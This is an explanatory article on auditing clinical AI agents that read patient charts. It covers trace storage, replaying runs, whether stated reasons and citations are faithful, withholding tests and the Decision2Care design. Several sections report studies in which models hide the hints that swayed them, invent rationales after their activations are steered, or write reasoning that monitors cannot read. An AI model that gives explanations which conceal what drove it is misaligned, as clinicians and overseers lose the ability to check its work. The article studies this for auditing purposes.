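A full trace contains the text of every record the agent read, so it duplicates the most sensitive parts of the chart. IHE generally advises against storing search results in logs and recommends deleting them regularly if they are stored. HL7 warns that saved prompts may contain patient data and need protection. The hospital has to control who reads the traces and log that access too.

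The model's input grows with every call as results accumulate, so saving all of it at every step also stores the same text repeatedly. Suppose the agent's instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of its six results takes 5,000. Saving the whole input at all seven steps (six requests and the answer) would take 119,000 tokens. Saving each piece once would preserve the same information in 32,000 tokens, plus a short list of which pieces the model received at each step and where the software truncated them.

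A hospital could store even less by keeping only the ID and version number of each record and retrieving the text from the chart when someone needs it. This works only if the record system keeps old versions.

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches records at Boston Children's Hospital for children who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease and could benefit from genome sequencing. A statistical model scores the patients, and an agent then reads notes from the charts of the highest-scoring patients. The developers gave privacy priority over tracing, which they disabled. They also turned off web browsing and sent all requests to a model service inside the hospital's network. They report that no identifiable patient data left the hospital.

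Some local records remained. The software saved its results after each patient so that an interrupted run could resume, and the system produced a final list of patients who needed testing. Liu and colleagues have also published their code, but their article doesn't specify whether the saved results included the tool calls, the prompts or the list of notes that the agent read for each patient.

That list matters because RESCUE reads at most ten notes per patient and picks them partly at random. Notes containing words such as "genetic" or "exome" get a fixed weight of 99, which makes the software more likely to pick them. The weight of other notes depends on their age and type. If a patient has 30 notes with those words, each has at most a one-in-three chance of selection. The rule is public, but a reviewer can't tell from it alone which notes the agent read.

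A genetic counsellor reviewed 15 of the patients the system had ranked highly and judged that testing was medically necessary for 13. One of those 13 already had an order for testing, which the agent had missed. With a list of the notes the agent had sampled, the developers could check whether it never received the order or received it and overlooked it.

The developers could have kept that list without patient data leaving the hospital. The model service was already inside the hospital's network, so they could presumably have stored a full trace there, under the same protection as the charts.

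### Why a replay can fail

Without a saved trace, a reviewer might rerun the agent's searches to reconstruct what it read, as the logging standards suggest. This can mislead the reviewer if the chart has since changed. Suppose the other clinic's PSA result reaches the invented patient's chart on 20 May, six days after the agent answered, but carries the February date of the blood test. A reviewer who repeats the PSA search in June gets ten results, including the 2.8, and may conclude that the agent ignored it.

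The reviewer would need to filter by the date the result entered the chart. Limiting the search to tests before 14 May wouldn't help, because the test was done in February. Corrections cause a similar problem if a new version of a note replaces the one the agent read. HL7 recommends that log entries refer to a specific version of a record, which helps if the old version still exists.

Rerunning the agent itself is even less reliable. The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model, and the hospital may have changed the prompt or a tool. Even with an identical set-up, random sampling can change the agent's choices. If the agent had a 90% chance of repeating each of its six choices, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A rerun that opened the scanned letter would show that the agent could have found it, but not what the agent read on 14 May.

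Developers can make reruns more consistent by giving the model fewer choices. Liu and colleagues found that their early agents were hard to control and their behaviour hard to reproduce, so they gave the agents database queries and scripts that people had already checked. Liu and colleagues don't report how much more consistent the agents became.

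## Can the agent's stated reason for opening a record be trusted?

An agent's stated reason for opening a record can be useful evidence, but even a convincing reason may leave out what led to the choice. In the invented case, the agent wrote that "the oncology letter will confirm whether there has been a recurrence". This reason is plausible, because a doctor might open the letter for the same reason, but it is faithful only if that expectation influenced the agent's choice. The agent might have written the same sentence even if it opened the letter because its prompt mentioned oncology letters.

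### Reasons written before and after a choice

Many agents write a reason, rₜ, before each tool call. The model then picks its action with that reason in its input, which in the notation used earlier is aₜ ~ π(a | cₜ, rₜ). The reason can therefore affect the choice, but it may not affect it much if the model was already very likely to make that request.

A reason written after the tool call can't have affected it. If a doctor later asks the agent why it opened the letter, the model generates a reply from the conversation so far. Its training favours replies that people find clear and sensible, but nobody can train it to match the true causes of its past choices, because nobody has a list of them. The model processes the same text again, so it may still have access to some information about the original calculation, but its reply doesn't have to use that information. A different model could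 read the same trace and write an equally convincing reason for a choice it didn't make.

### Planting a cause to see whether the model mentions it

Researchers can't normally observe why a model gave an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete explanation would mention the hint.

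Miles Turpin and colleagues set this pattern in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added text that hinted at a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the added text. In 2025, Anthropic ran the same kind of test on reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which extends that work, the models failed to acknowledge the hint's influence even in this longer reasoning.

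*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on general-knowledge and science questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 11.8% of these, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. Similarly, a hospital that saves an agent's closing explanation but not its earlier reasoning could lose a lot of evidence about what influenced the agent.

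The rates depend on how researchers count a mention. In *Lie to Me*, one automated method rated 69.7% of responses as faithful and another 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint may not always make the reasoning unfaithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B first, and the model might then find an argument that does determine its answer. But a reviewer who wants to know why an agent opened one record before another still needs to know about the hint.

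### Tests with medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that answer 85% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and ChatGPT-5 74%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

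They also had each model explain its answer step by step, then removed from the question the information each step relied on, one step at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The other steps may still have mattered, because a patient can have several findings that each point to the same diagnosis.

A larger audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), covered 14 models and about 364,000 responses to altered medical questions. The researchers tested whether changing clinically meaningful details also changed the models' written reasoning, and concluded that the reasoning was "largely decorative". Both studies used set questions, so the models had no records to choose from.

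### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Newer models don't necessarily write more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of the company's new flagship model is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one type of test, researchers changed something in the model's input, and a second model read the reasoning to judge whether the change had influenced the answer. The score combined how often this second model detected a real influence with how often it correctly found none.

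Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing at all. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed on one set of health questions, "Missing Evidence", but not on another, "Patient Opinion". The change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".

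On the "Patient Opinion" questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than Sol's did. Young found the reverse, that the reasoning was more informative than the answer. A reviewer therefore needs both the reasoning and the answer, because where the influence is mentioned can vary with the model and the question.

Hospitals may also have less reasoning to read in future. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release and estimated that it could solve competition maths problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. The institute also found that OpenAI's service sometimes left out the summary of the reasoning, with up to 80% of summaries missing on long simulated cyberattacks. If the same happened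 with a clinical agent, the hospital would have no stated reason for many of its choices.

### Do agents act on the reasons they write?

None of these experiments tested the reasons an agent gives for opening records in a patient's chart, and no published study appears to have done so. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review from October, identifies the multiple-choice study by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest existing test of faithfulness in clinical reasoning. The evidence on searching comes from outside medicine.

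*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined small models trained to search for answers. On questions that required several facts, a judge model rated 81.7% of one agent's searches as well motivated by the thought before them, but only 56.4% of its thoughts as properly using the results of the previous search. The first figure measures whether a thought and a search fit together, so an agent that had already selected a search could score just as well by writing a thought to match.

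Agents can also write down a judgement and then not act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), search agents assessed each result as they went, but rarely decided to stop after a run of results they had judged useless.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator to find where gaps between agents' reasoning and actions arise. The agents mostly carried out the action they had announced, but that action didn't always follow from their reasoning. About a third of the interpretable errors by Anthropic's Haiku model came from misapplying a rule it had stated. So a reviewer who finds that an agent did what it announced should still check whether the announced action made sense.

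There is better evidence that reasoning written before an action can drive it. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers created pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, moved the file in 45 of the 114 unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. When given the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs. A second small model behaved similarly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in simple grid worlds, where actions followed reasoning that researchers had taken from other decisions.

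These experiments show that changing the reasoning can change the action, but the reasoning a model gives may still omit something that influenced what the model wrote.

### What researchers have found inside the models

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which researchers can search for signs of a choice before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with two small open models that had to decide whether to call a tool. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from the activations just before the reasoning began. The probe scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

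The reasoning still mattered in some cases. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so the model may have changed its decision while writing in up to a fifth of cases.

To test whether the early signal caused the decision, the researchers took the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Comparable changes taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

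When the intervention changed a model's decision, the model often wrote reasons for the new one. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. With altered activations, it wrote a rationale for setting the volume to 100. In one set of tests, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the intervention made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the judges found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call. The researchers had caused the new decisions by altering the activations, but the written reasons didn't mention this.

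Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a similar signal in seven models. They identified it from coding requests that differed by one verb, such as "write" instead of "discuss", then tested it in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. In Qwen3-8B, removing the signal stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns that had none. A random change of the same size affected at most 1.5%.

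These methods are far from ready for hospital use. They address whether a model calls a tool at all, while a reviewer usually wants to know why it opened one record and not another. The main experiments used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which most commercial services don't give hospitals. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, as the LLENS developers do, could try them. Even then, a strong signal for "call a tool" wouldn't show which sentence in the chart produced it.

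### Did the cited record produce the answer?

A citation is also a kind of stated reason, and it can be accurate without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. A doctor can check the first two conditions by reading. The third fails when the model already has an answer and then finds a passage to match it, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

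In the invented case, the oncology letter contains the words "no evidence of recurrence", but the model might have concluded "no recurrence" because the latest PSA value looked low, and then cited the letter as support.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model designed to cite its sources. They took a short phrase, typically two to four tokens, from one of its answers and added it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before.

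Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, with a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

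Between 9.1% and 14.8% of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the models and the scoring differed, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

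One version of the test planted words in a document that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that document again in 79% to 90% of cases, but it cited the document every time in the control run, so the high rate alone is not cause for alarm.

When a citation moves to the altered passage, it shows that a few matching words can be enough to get a passage cited. That is a risk in charts, where doctors often copy phrases such as "no evidence of recurrence" from one note to the next. The move doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because the altered passage now contains words that seem to support the answer.

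### Withholding a record to test its influence

Reviewers can test whether a piece of information influenced the model, without relying on the model's account, by changing the input and running the model again. They need the saved input because the chart may have changed since the original run. Withholding information can test its influence on either the answer or the choice of record.

To test whether record i influenced the answer, the reviewer removes it and measures the change in how likely the answer is:

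- effect on the answer = P(answer | all records) − P(answer | all records except i)

To test a stated reason for opening a record, the reviewer changes the earlier finding that supposedly prompted it:

- effect on the choice = P(opens record | original finding) − P(opens record | changed finding)

Suppose an agent reads a scan report that recommends a biopsy, then requests the pathology reports and gives the recommendation as its reason. A reviewer replays that step 20 times with the original report and 20 times with the recommendation deleted. The counts here are invented. The agent requests the pathology reports in 18 of the first 20 replays and 5 of the second 20:

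- difference: 18/20 − 5/20 = 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65
- standard error: √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.12
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.118 ≈ 0.23

The recommendation therefore raised the chance of the request by 65 percentage points, with a range of about 42 to 88. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to samples this small, gives a range of 35 to 81. With either range, the recommendation almost certainly influenced the agent's requests. The agent still requested the reports a quarter of the time without it, so it wasn't the only influence. The test measures a tendency, so it can't establish what happened in the one run the patient's doctor saw.

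If the second count had been 15, the difference would have been 15 points with a margin of 23, and the reviewer couldn't have told whether the recommendation had any effect. With 100 replays of each version and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 10 points.

The replay has to start before the model writes its reason. If the saved sentence "the scan report recommends a biopsy" stays in the input, the model may follow it even though the reviewer has deleted the recommendation from the report, much as Qwen3-8B followed the swapped reasoning. The reviewer should also run a control that deletes an unrelated sentence of similar length instead, because any edit can change what a model does.

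Agents can fail this kind of test. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) altered the evidence available to agents that could take actions such as issuing refunds. Some agents retrieved relevant information but still acted when the decisive evidence was missing. If a clinical agent opened the pathology reports just as often without the recommendation, its stated reason would be doubtful.

### How a second record can hide an influence

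A withholding test can also miss a real influence. Suppose the oncology letter and a urology note both contain "no evidence of recurrence". A reviewer runs 20 replays of each version, again with invented counts:

| Records the model received | Replays that answered "no recurrence" |
|---|---|
| Both | 18 of 20 |
| Without the letter | 18 of 20 |
| Without the urology note | 17 of 20 |
| Without either | 6 of 20 |

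Because the two records share a statement, each looks unimportant when it is removed alone. Removing both shows that the answer depended heavily on that statement. Testing every combination isn't practical, since the 18 records in the invented case have 262,144 possible subsets. A reviewer could instead group records that contain the same finding and remove each group together.

An agent that can keep searching may also find a substitute for evidence that has been removed. In *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025), researchers masked the region that a tool had selected, and the score didn't fall because the tool found another region. They concluded that the test should intervene on the evidence the agent adopts. With a patient's chart, a reviewer can test whether the answer depended on a record by removing the record, blocking further searches and rerunning only the final answer. To test whether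 the agent could have managed without the record, the reviewer can let it keep searching and note where else it finds the information.

Testing the reasons for all six tool calls in the invented case, with two versions per call and 20 replays of each version, would take 240 replays, not counting controls. That is reasonable when investigating a serious error, but probably too much to do for every patient.

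### Why an imperfect reason can still help a reviewer

An incomplete rationale can still be useful. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Young's results are also somewhat encouraging, because the hint appeared in the reasoning or the answer in 88.2% of the cases where the model followed it.

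A rationale can also help a reader catch a mistake, whether or not it reflects what actually led the model to open the record. The oncology letter in the invented case was eleven months old. A doctor who read the model's reason for opening it could object that the letter was too old to confirm anything about the patient's current condition, and then look for newer results.

The evidence for this benefit comes mostly from AI monitors, which had a specific question to answer about each case. A doctor with a full clinic may read less carefully, and a fluent explanation could persuade her to accept a poor search. Holmes and colleagues' review of RadOnc-GPT's answers can't show which effect is stronger, because it didn't compare oncologists who had the agent's rationales with oncologists who didn't.

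## Can each retrieval choice be recorded as a decision that reviewers can re-run?

Developers can record each retrieval choice as a decision that reviewers can re-run if the model scores a written list of options instead of writing its own requests. A reviewer can then see which options the agent passed over and how much lower they scored, and can ask the model the same question again. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, a November preprint by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes such an agent, Decision2Care. It writes no reasons for its choices, so reviewers examine its scores instead.

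### How Decision2Care picks a record

Decision2Care has two parts. A decision model reads what the agent has retrieved so far and gives each listed option a probability. A controller, which is ordinary software, then follows fixed rules to act on those probabilities. In the main experiments the decision model was Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI announced on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Such models don't generate text. Their probabilities can come from an output layer trained for the purpose or from a language model's scores for the possible answers, as *SO-Arena* (2026) explains.

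The model answers two kinds of question. One is a choice among K named options, o₁ to o_K. Given the current chart state s and the question q, the model returns a probability for each option:

- pₖ = P(oₖ | s, q), where the K probabilities add up to 1

The other kind is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now. A diagnosis then proceeds in rounds:

1. The model scores the remaining tools (physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging and home medications) and the option of giving a final diagnosis. The controller takes the most probable one.
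2. Further questions pick items within that tool. For the examination, the model answers a yes-or-no question about each body system, and the controller fetches the findings for every system that scores 0.5 or more. For imaging, the model chooses one study or none.
3. The controller adds the results to the chart state, and the next round begins.

The rounds end when "final diagnosis" wins, when no other option is left, or after 30 actions. The model then picks a diagnosis code by working down the branches of ICD-10-CM, a standard classification of diseases. On average, Jev answered 233 questions per patient, in 14 requests.

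As in MIRA's simulated record system, ordering a test only reveals an existing result. The hospital had a report on file for 72% of the CT scans the agent requested, but for only 15% of the MRI scans. If there was no report, the tool returned a message that none was available.

At each step, the software saves the question, the chart state, the probabilities and the rule that the controller applied, whereas nobody writes down an ordinary agent's policy, π. The controller chooses an option with a probability of 0.51 over one with 0.49 every time the model returns those numbers, while an agent that drew at random using the same probabilities would choose it only about half the time. The saved probabilities are therefore not the chances that the agent will take each action.

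### A lung clot after gallbladder surgery

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. From the history alone, the model gave this a probability of 0.05 and gave 0.89 to cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, although the patient no longer had a gallbladder. Cholecystitis was listed in the history as the reason for the operation, which may explain the mistake. The model's probability for an embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and 0.96 after a chest CT scan.

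Bao and colleagues took these readings after the run by asking the model a separate question about each saved chart state, so the readings did not steer the agent. The rise from 0.45 to 0.96 is good evidence that the chest scan changed the model's assessment, but it doesn't show why the agent opened the scan report. To determine that, a reviewer needs the scores the controller used at the time, which are also in the log.

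This example was selected from work-ups in which a guideline-recommended test corrected a wrong leading diagnosis, so it shows the method at its clearest. Across all 546 admissions in the study, the correct disease ranked first in 71.4% of runs based on the history alone and in 93.3% by the end of the work-up. In an average run, the results changed the leading disease from wrong to right for about 124 patients and from right to wrong for four.

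### Accuracy against an agent that writes text

Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and requests as text. Other researchers had adapted MIRA-v2 from Ferber and colleagues' agent MIRA so that it could run on a hospital's own servers. Each system diagnosed the same 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV five times. The admissions covered 12 diseases.

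| System | Correct diagnoses | Correct in cholecystitis | Median time per patient | Cost of one run on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care with Jev | 86.5% | 77.7% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 81.2% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 85.7% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 91.0% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

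For the significance tests, Bao and colleagues counted a patient as correctly diagnosed if at least three of the five runs were right. Decision2Care did not differ significantly from MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B (p = 0.78). It was significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 (p = 0.023) or Claude Sonnet 5 (p < 0.001).

Cholecystitis accounts for more than half of Decision2Care's shortfall against each of those two. In 103 of its 144 wrong answers for patients with cholecystitis, Decision2Care coded gallstones without inflammation. Cholecystitis was among its top five diagnoses in 139 of the 144. When Bao and colleagues tested each disease separately and corrected for the number of tests, only the gap with Claude Sonnet 5 in cholecystitis remained significant. But seven of the diseases had 21 patients or fewer, so the study could easily have missed real differences in those.

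Decision2Care also had an advantage because it received the patient's recorded history, while MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient. In 164 of the 546 admissions, the history described part of the patient's time in the emergency department, which the simulated patient had instructions not to reveal freely. This may not have mattered much, since Decision2Care's accuracy, weighted by disease, was 84.6% both for the 437 admissions from MIRA-v2's own test set and for the 321 of them whose history contained no such description. Bao and colleagues don't report MIRA-v2's accuracy on those 321.

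As with MIRA, nobody gave the same model every result at once, so the comparison can't show whether choosing its own records made Decision2Care more accurate. It does show that an agent can gather findings and reach a diagnosis without writing free text, though somewhat less accurately than the strongest alternatives.

The log also records treatment choices. For a patient with appendicitis and a listed allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the agent first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone. An allergy check flagged ceftriaxone, then flagged cefazolin in the next attempt. The third combination, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed. A pharmacist could follow that sequence without interpreting an explanation.

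A language model compared the drug orders with guidelines and classified 88.2% of Decision2Care's decisions as adherent, against 58.7% to 79.7% for MIRA-v2 and 81.4% for the care the hospital documented on the first day. The comparison included only patients whom every system had diagnosed correctly.

### Removing results from the chart

Because the charts were saved, Bao and colleagues could easily test the effect of withholding a source. They took the records gathered in each work-up, removed one source, and had the model diagnose the patient again without further searching.

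| Source removed | Patients who had it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase | 152 | −9.9 points |

Among the 37 pancreatitis patients who had results for lipase and amylase, two pancreatic enzymes, removing those results cut accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other single source made no difference for those patients. This is strong evidence that the diagnosis depended on the enzyme results.

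Across all diseases, removing routine blood tests, the examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. Those sources may still matter, because a finding recorded in two sources is still available when only one is removed.

These tests examine the diagnosis, but a reviewer may want to know why the agent opened a particular record. Testing that took 40 replays in the earlier biopsy example. Decision2Care's model returns a score for each request, so a few requests with each version of the chart might be enough. Bao and colleagues don't report testing individual retrieval choices this way.

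Even repeating whole work-ups is practical at this speed. At the median time per work-up, 240 would take about nine minutes, compared with more than six hours for MIRA-v2, and would cost about 58 cents.

### Four confident mistakes

After each work-up, the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether its proposed diagnosis was the main one for that admission. Bao and colleagues treated the score for that answer as the agent's confidence. They set a threshold of 0.70, intending to accept the agent's diagnosis for about half the patients and send the rest to a clinician. In the run they examined most closely, 269 of the 546 diagnoses met the threshold, and all but four of those were correct. The other 67 errors fell below it.

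To trace the four errors that passed, the researchers repeated the confidence question at every saved step. In each case, confidence jumped from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. When they removed that report, the model gave the correct diagnosis for three of the four patients.

The remaining patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent gave that diagnosis. It never requested the pancreatic enzymes, although the hospital had a lipase result on file. When the researchers added this result, the diagnosis stayed the same but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. Removing the ultrasound report did not correct the diagnosis either, so the audit explains the high confidence better than the error.

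One of the other three may not be a clear mistake. The patient had a CT scan the day after gallbladder surgery. The agent coded the abdominal bleeding described in the report, while the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

The researchers already knew that these four diagnoses were wrong, but a clinician reviewing a new patient wouldn't know whether a diagnosis was right. A sudden jump in probability after one report isn't a warning sign by itself, because the same thing happened in the patient whose lung clot was correctly diagnosed as an embolism.

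### How much of the chart did it read?

Bao and colleagues examined the agent's reading most closely in a task where it predicted death rather than made a diagnosis. Eight hours after a patient arrived in the emergency department, the agent chose which available records to read and when to stop, then estimated the patient's risk of death. Three intensive-care clinicians each reviewed the same 72 cases, for a total of 216 reviews.

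The clinicians received every record the agent could have opened, a median of 124 per case. Before seeing the agent's work, they made their own predictions and marked the records they considered essential. The agent had read a median of 54% of the records in each case, but it had read 92.8% of the available records that the clinicians marked (1,297 of 1,397). Opening the same number of records at random would have covered about half of the marked ones.

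The clinicians then looked at what the agent had read and in what order. In 196 of the 216 reviews, they found no essential record that the agent had left unread. Of the 20 reviews in which they did find one, 15 concerned patients with sepsis or acute kidney injury, and 12 came from the same clinician.

In 122 reviews (56%), including all 21 of patients with a pulmonary embolism, the clinician thought the agent had taken an unnecessary step. The agent found most of what the clinicians wanted, but it also exposed information they thought it didn't need.

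In eight of the cases, a formatting error removed the numbers from 11 laboratory results before they reached the model. A list of retrieved records would show all 11 as read, but the saved chart state would reveal the error.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent predicted death as well as the clinicians did, but 72 cases are too few to establish that. They compared the predictions using the AUROC, the chance that a patient who died had received a higher predicted risk than one who survived. For death within 30 days, the agent scored 0.707 and the clinicians' average prediction scored 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.12 in the clinicians' favour to 0.08 in the agent's. They had deliberately included many cases that the agent got wrong, which lowered its score. After they adjusted for this, the agent scored 0.903 and the clinicians 0.923, but the adjusted sample was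 only as informative as about 15 cases.

The prediction itself has broader support. It scored 0.871 on 8,565 entries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV and 0.813 on 555 Stanford patients with pulmonary embolism.

### Does a re-run give the same choice?

A re-run usually gives the same choice, but Jev sometimes answers identical requests differently. When Bao and colleagues repeated their treatment questions with unchanged information, the probabilities moved by 0.012 on average. Of 3,875 decisions in favour of a treatment, 73 (about 1.9%) crossed the 0.50 threshold.

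A small change in a score can also change what the agent reads. Suppose a blood test scored 0.51 in the original run and the agent fetched it. If the test scores 0.49 in the re-run, the agent leaves it out, and every later question is about a chart without that result. Of the 546 patients, 451 received the same diagnosis in all five full runs. A reviewer should therefore use the saved log to establish what happened, and re-runs to test what would have changed it.

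To re-run a decision, the reviewer also needs the same model. Bao and colleagues used Jev 1.13.0 through TypeSafe's service, which may not keep that version available. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026), a small test of Jev on 30 invented cases, notes that its result file didn't record the model revision.

Bao and colleagues address the concern about relying on one company's model by testing two others on their own hardware. With the same controller, tools and questions, accuracy was 85.9% for PPLX decider v1.2 and 87.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Neither result differed significantly from Jev's. Qwen is a general language model, and the researchers obtained its probabilities by labelling each option with a letter and measuring how likely the model was to produce each letter next. Both models ran on a single NVIDIA DGX Spark computer, so a hospital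 could keep a fixed version and its patients' records on site.

In these tests, PPLX correctly diagnosed 80.6% of cholecystitis patients and Qwen 87.8%, so the researchers argue that the format of listed options didn't cause Jev's lower score. The models' totals are similar, but their mistakes differ. Jev was right for 91.5% of pancreatitis patients and Qwen for 82.7%. For urinary infections the figures were 82.2% and 52.2%, though there were only 18 such patients. A hospital that changed models would need to check accuracy on each disease again.

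Rewording the questions, reordering the options or changing the format of the record made little difference to accuracy, which changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points across 14 variants. The only change that remained significant after correction was a fall of about two points when laboratory results lacked reference ranges and markers for abnormal values.

### What does a probability of 0.7 mean?

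Bao and colleagues tested whether correct diagnoses tended to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.831. MIRA-v2's measure, which compares the answers from five work-ups, scored between 0.827 and 0.870. These figures measure ranking, not calibration. A confidence of 0.7 means about a 70% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated.

The published averages suggest that Jev's confidence was poorly calibrated here. Mean confidence was 0.65, which was too low given that 86.5% of the diagnoses were correct. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, mean confidence was 0.38, which was too high for an accuracy of 22.2%. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital would have to assess calibration and set thresholds with its own patients.

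A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested how well an open model of the same type predicted death in hospital. It ranked patients very well (AUROC 0.926), but its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, was 0.286. Adjusting the scores with 50 to 200 local examples reduced the error to 0.007.

Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, found median calibration errors of only 0.05 to 0.07 on text tasks for four models, including a later version of Jev. The models did worse when they had to weigh several findings. The best model assigned 56% of emergency patients to the correct urgency level, compared with 85% for triage nurses. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports no practical calibration advantage over GPT-6 Sol, which generates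 text, and recommends checking the probabilities for each task before clinical use.

None of this work tests the probability that the agent should open a particular record next. Reviewers can compare a diagnosis with the one in the chart, but they usually have no recorded answer for whether a chest scan or a blood test was the better next step. Until someone defines a correct answer, they can treat these scores as little more than a ranking of the options.

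Hospitals can get a confidence score from a single run without a decision agent. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), the same model that powered an agent scored whether the agent had gathered sufficient evidence, without seeing its reasoning or diagnosis. On MIRA-v2's cases, 98.91% of the diagnoses in the higher-scoring half passed. This method did as well as measuring agreement across five runs and used about 80% less computing.

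### What the log leaves out

Saved probabilities can help a reviewer judge how close a decision was. If a chest scan scored 0.44 and a final diagnosis 0.42, the agent nearly gave its diagnosis without requesting the scan. An ordinary agent's trace would contain only the request. But the log of probabilities doesn't show what in the model produced either number. A reviewer can remove a finding and re-run the decision to see whether the scores change, but has to think of the right finding to remove, with no written rationale to suggest one.

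The agent also can't request anything that its menu omits. In the invented prostate case, an agent whose menu had no option for outside letters could never open the other clinic's scanned letter. The model would never score that letter, so the log wouldn't contain even a low score for it. To find the omission, a reviewer would have to compare the menu with an index of the chart.

Bao and colleagues see the fixed menu partly as a safeguard, because the agent can't choose a test that doesn't exist. They also note that developers can add options in plain text without retraining the model. They suggest that a text-generating model could propose options for the decision model to score. The agent could then consider options beyond the fixed menu, but a reviewer would have to ask why the first model had left an option out.

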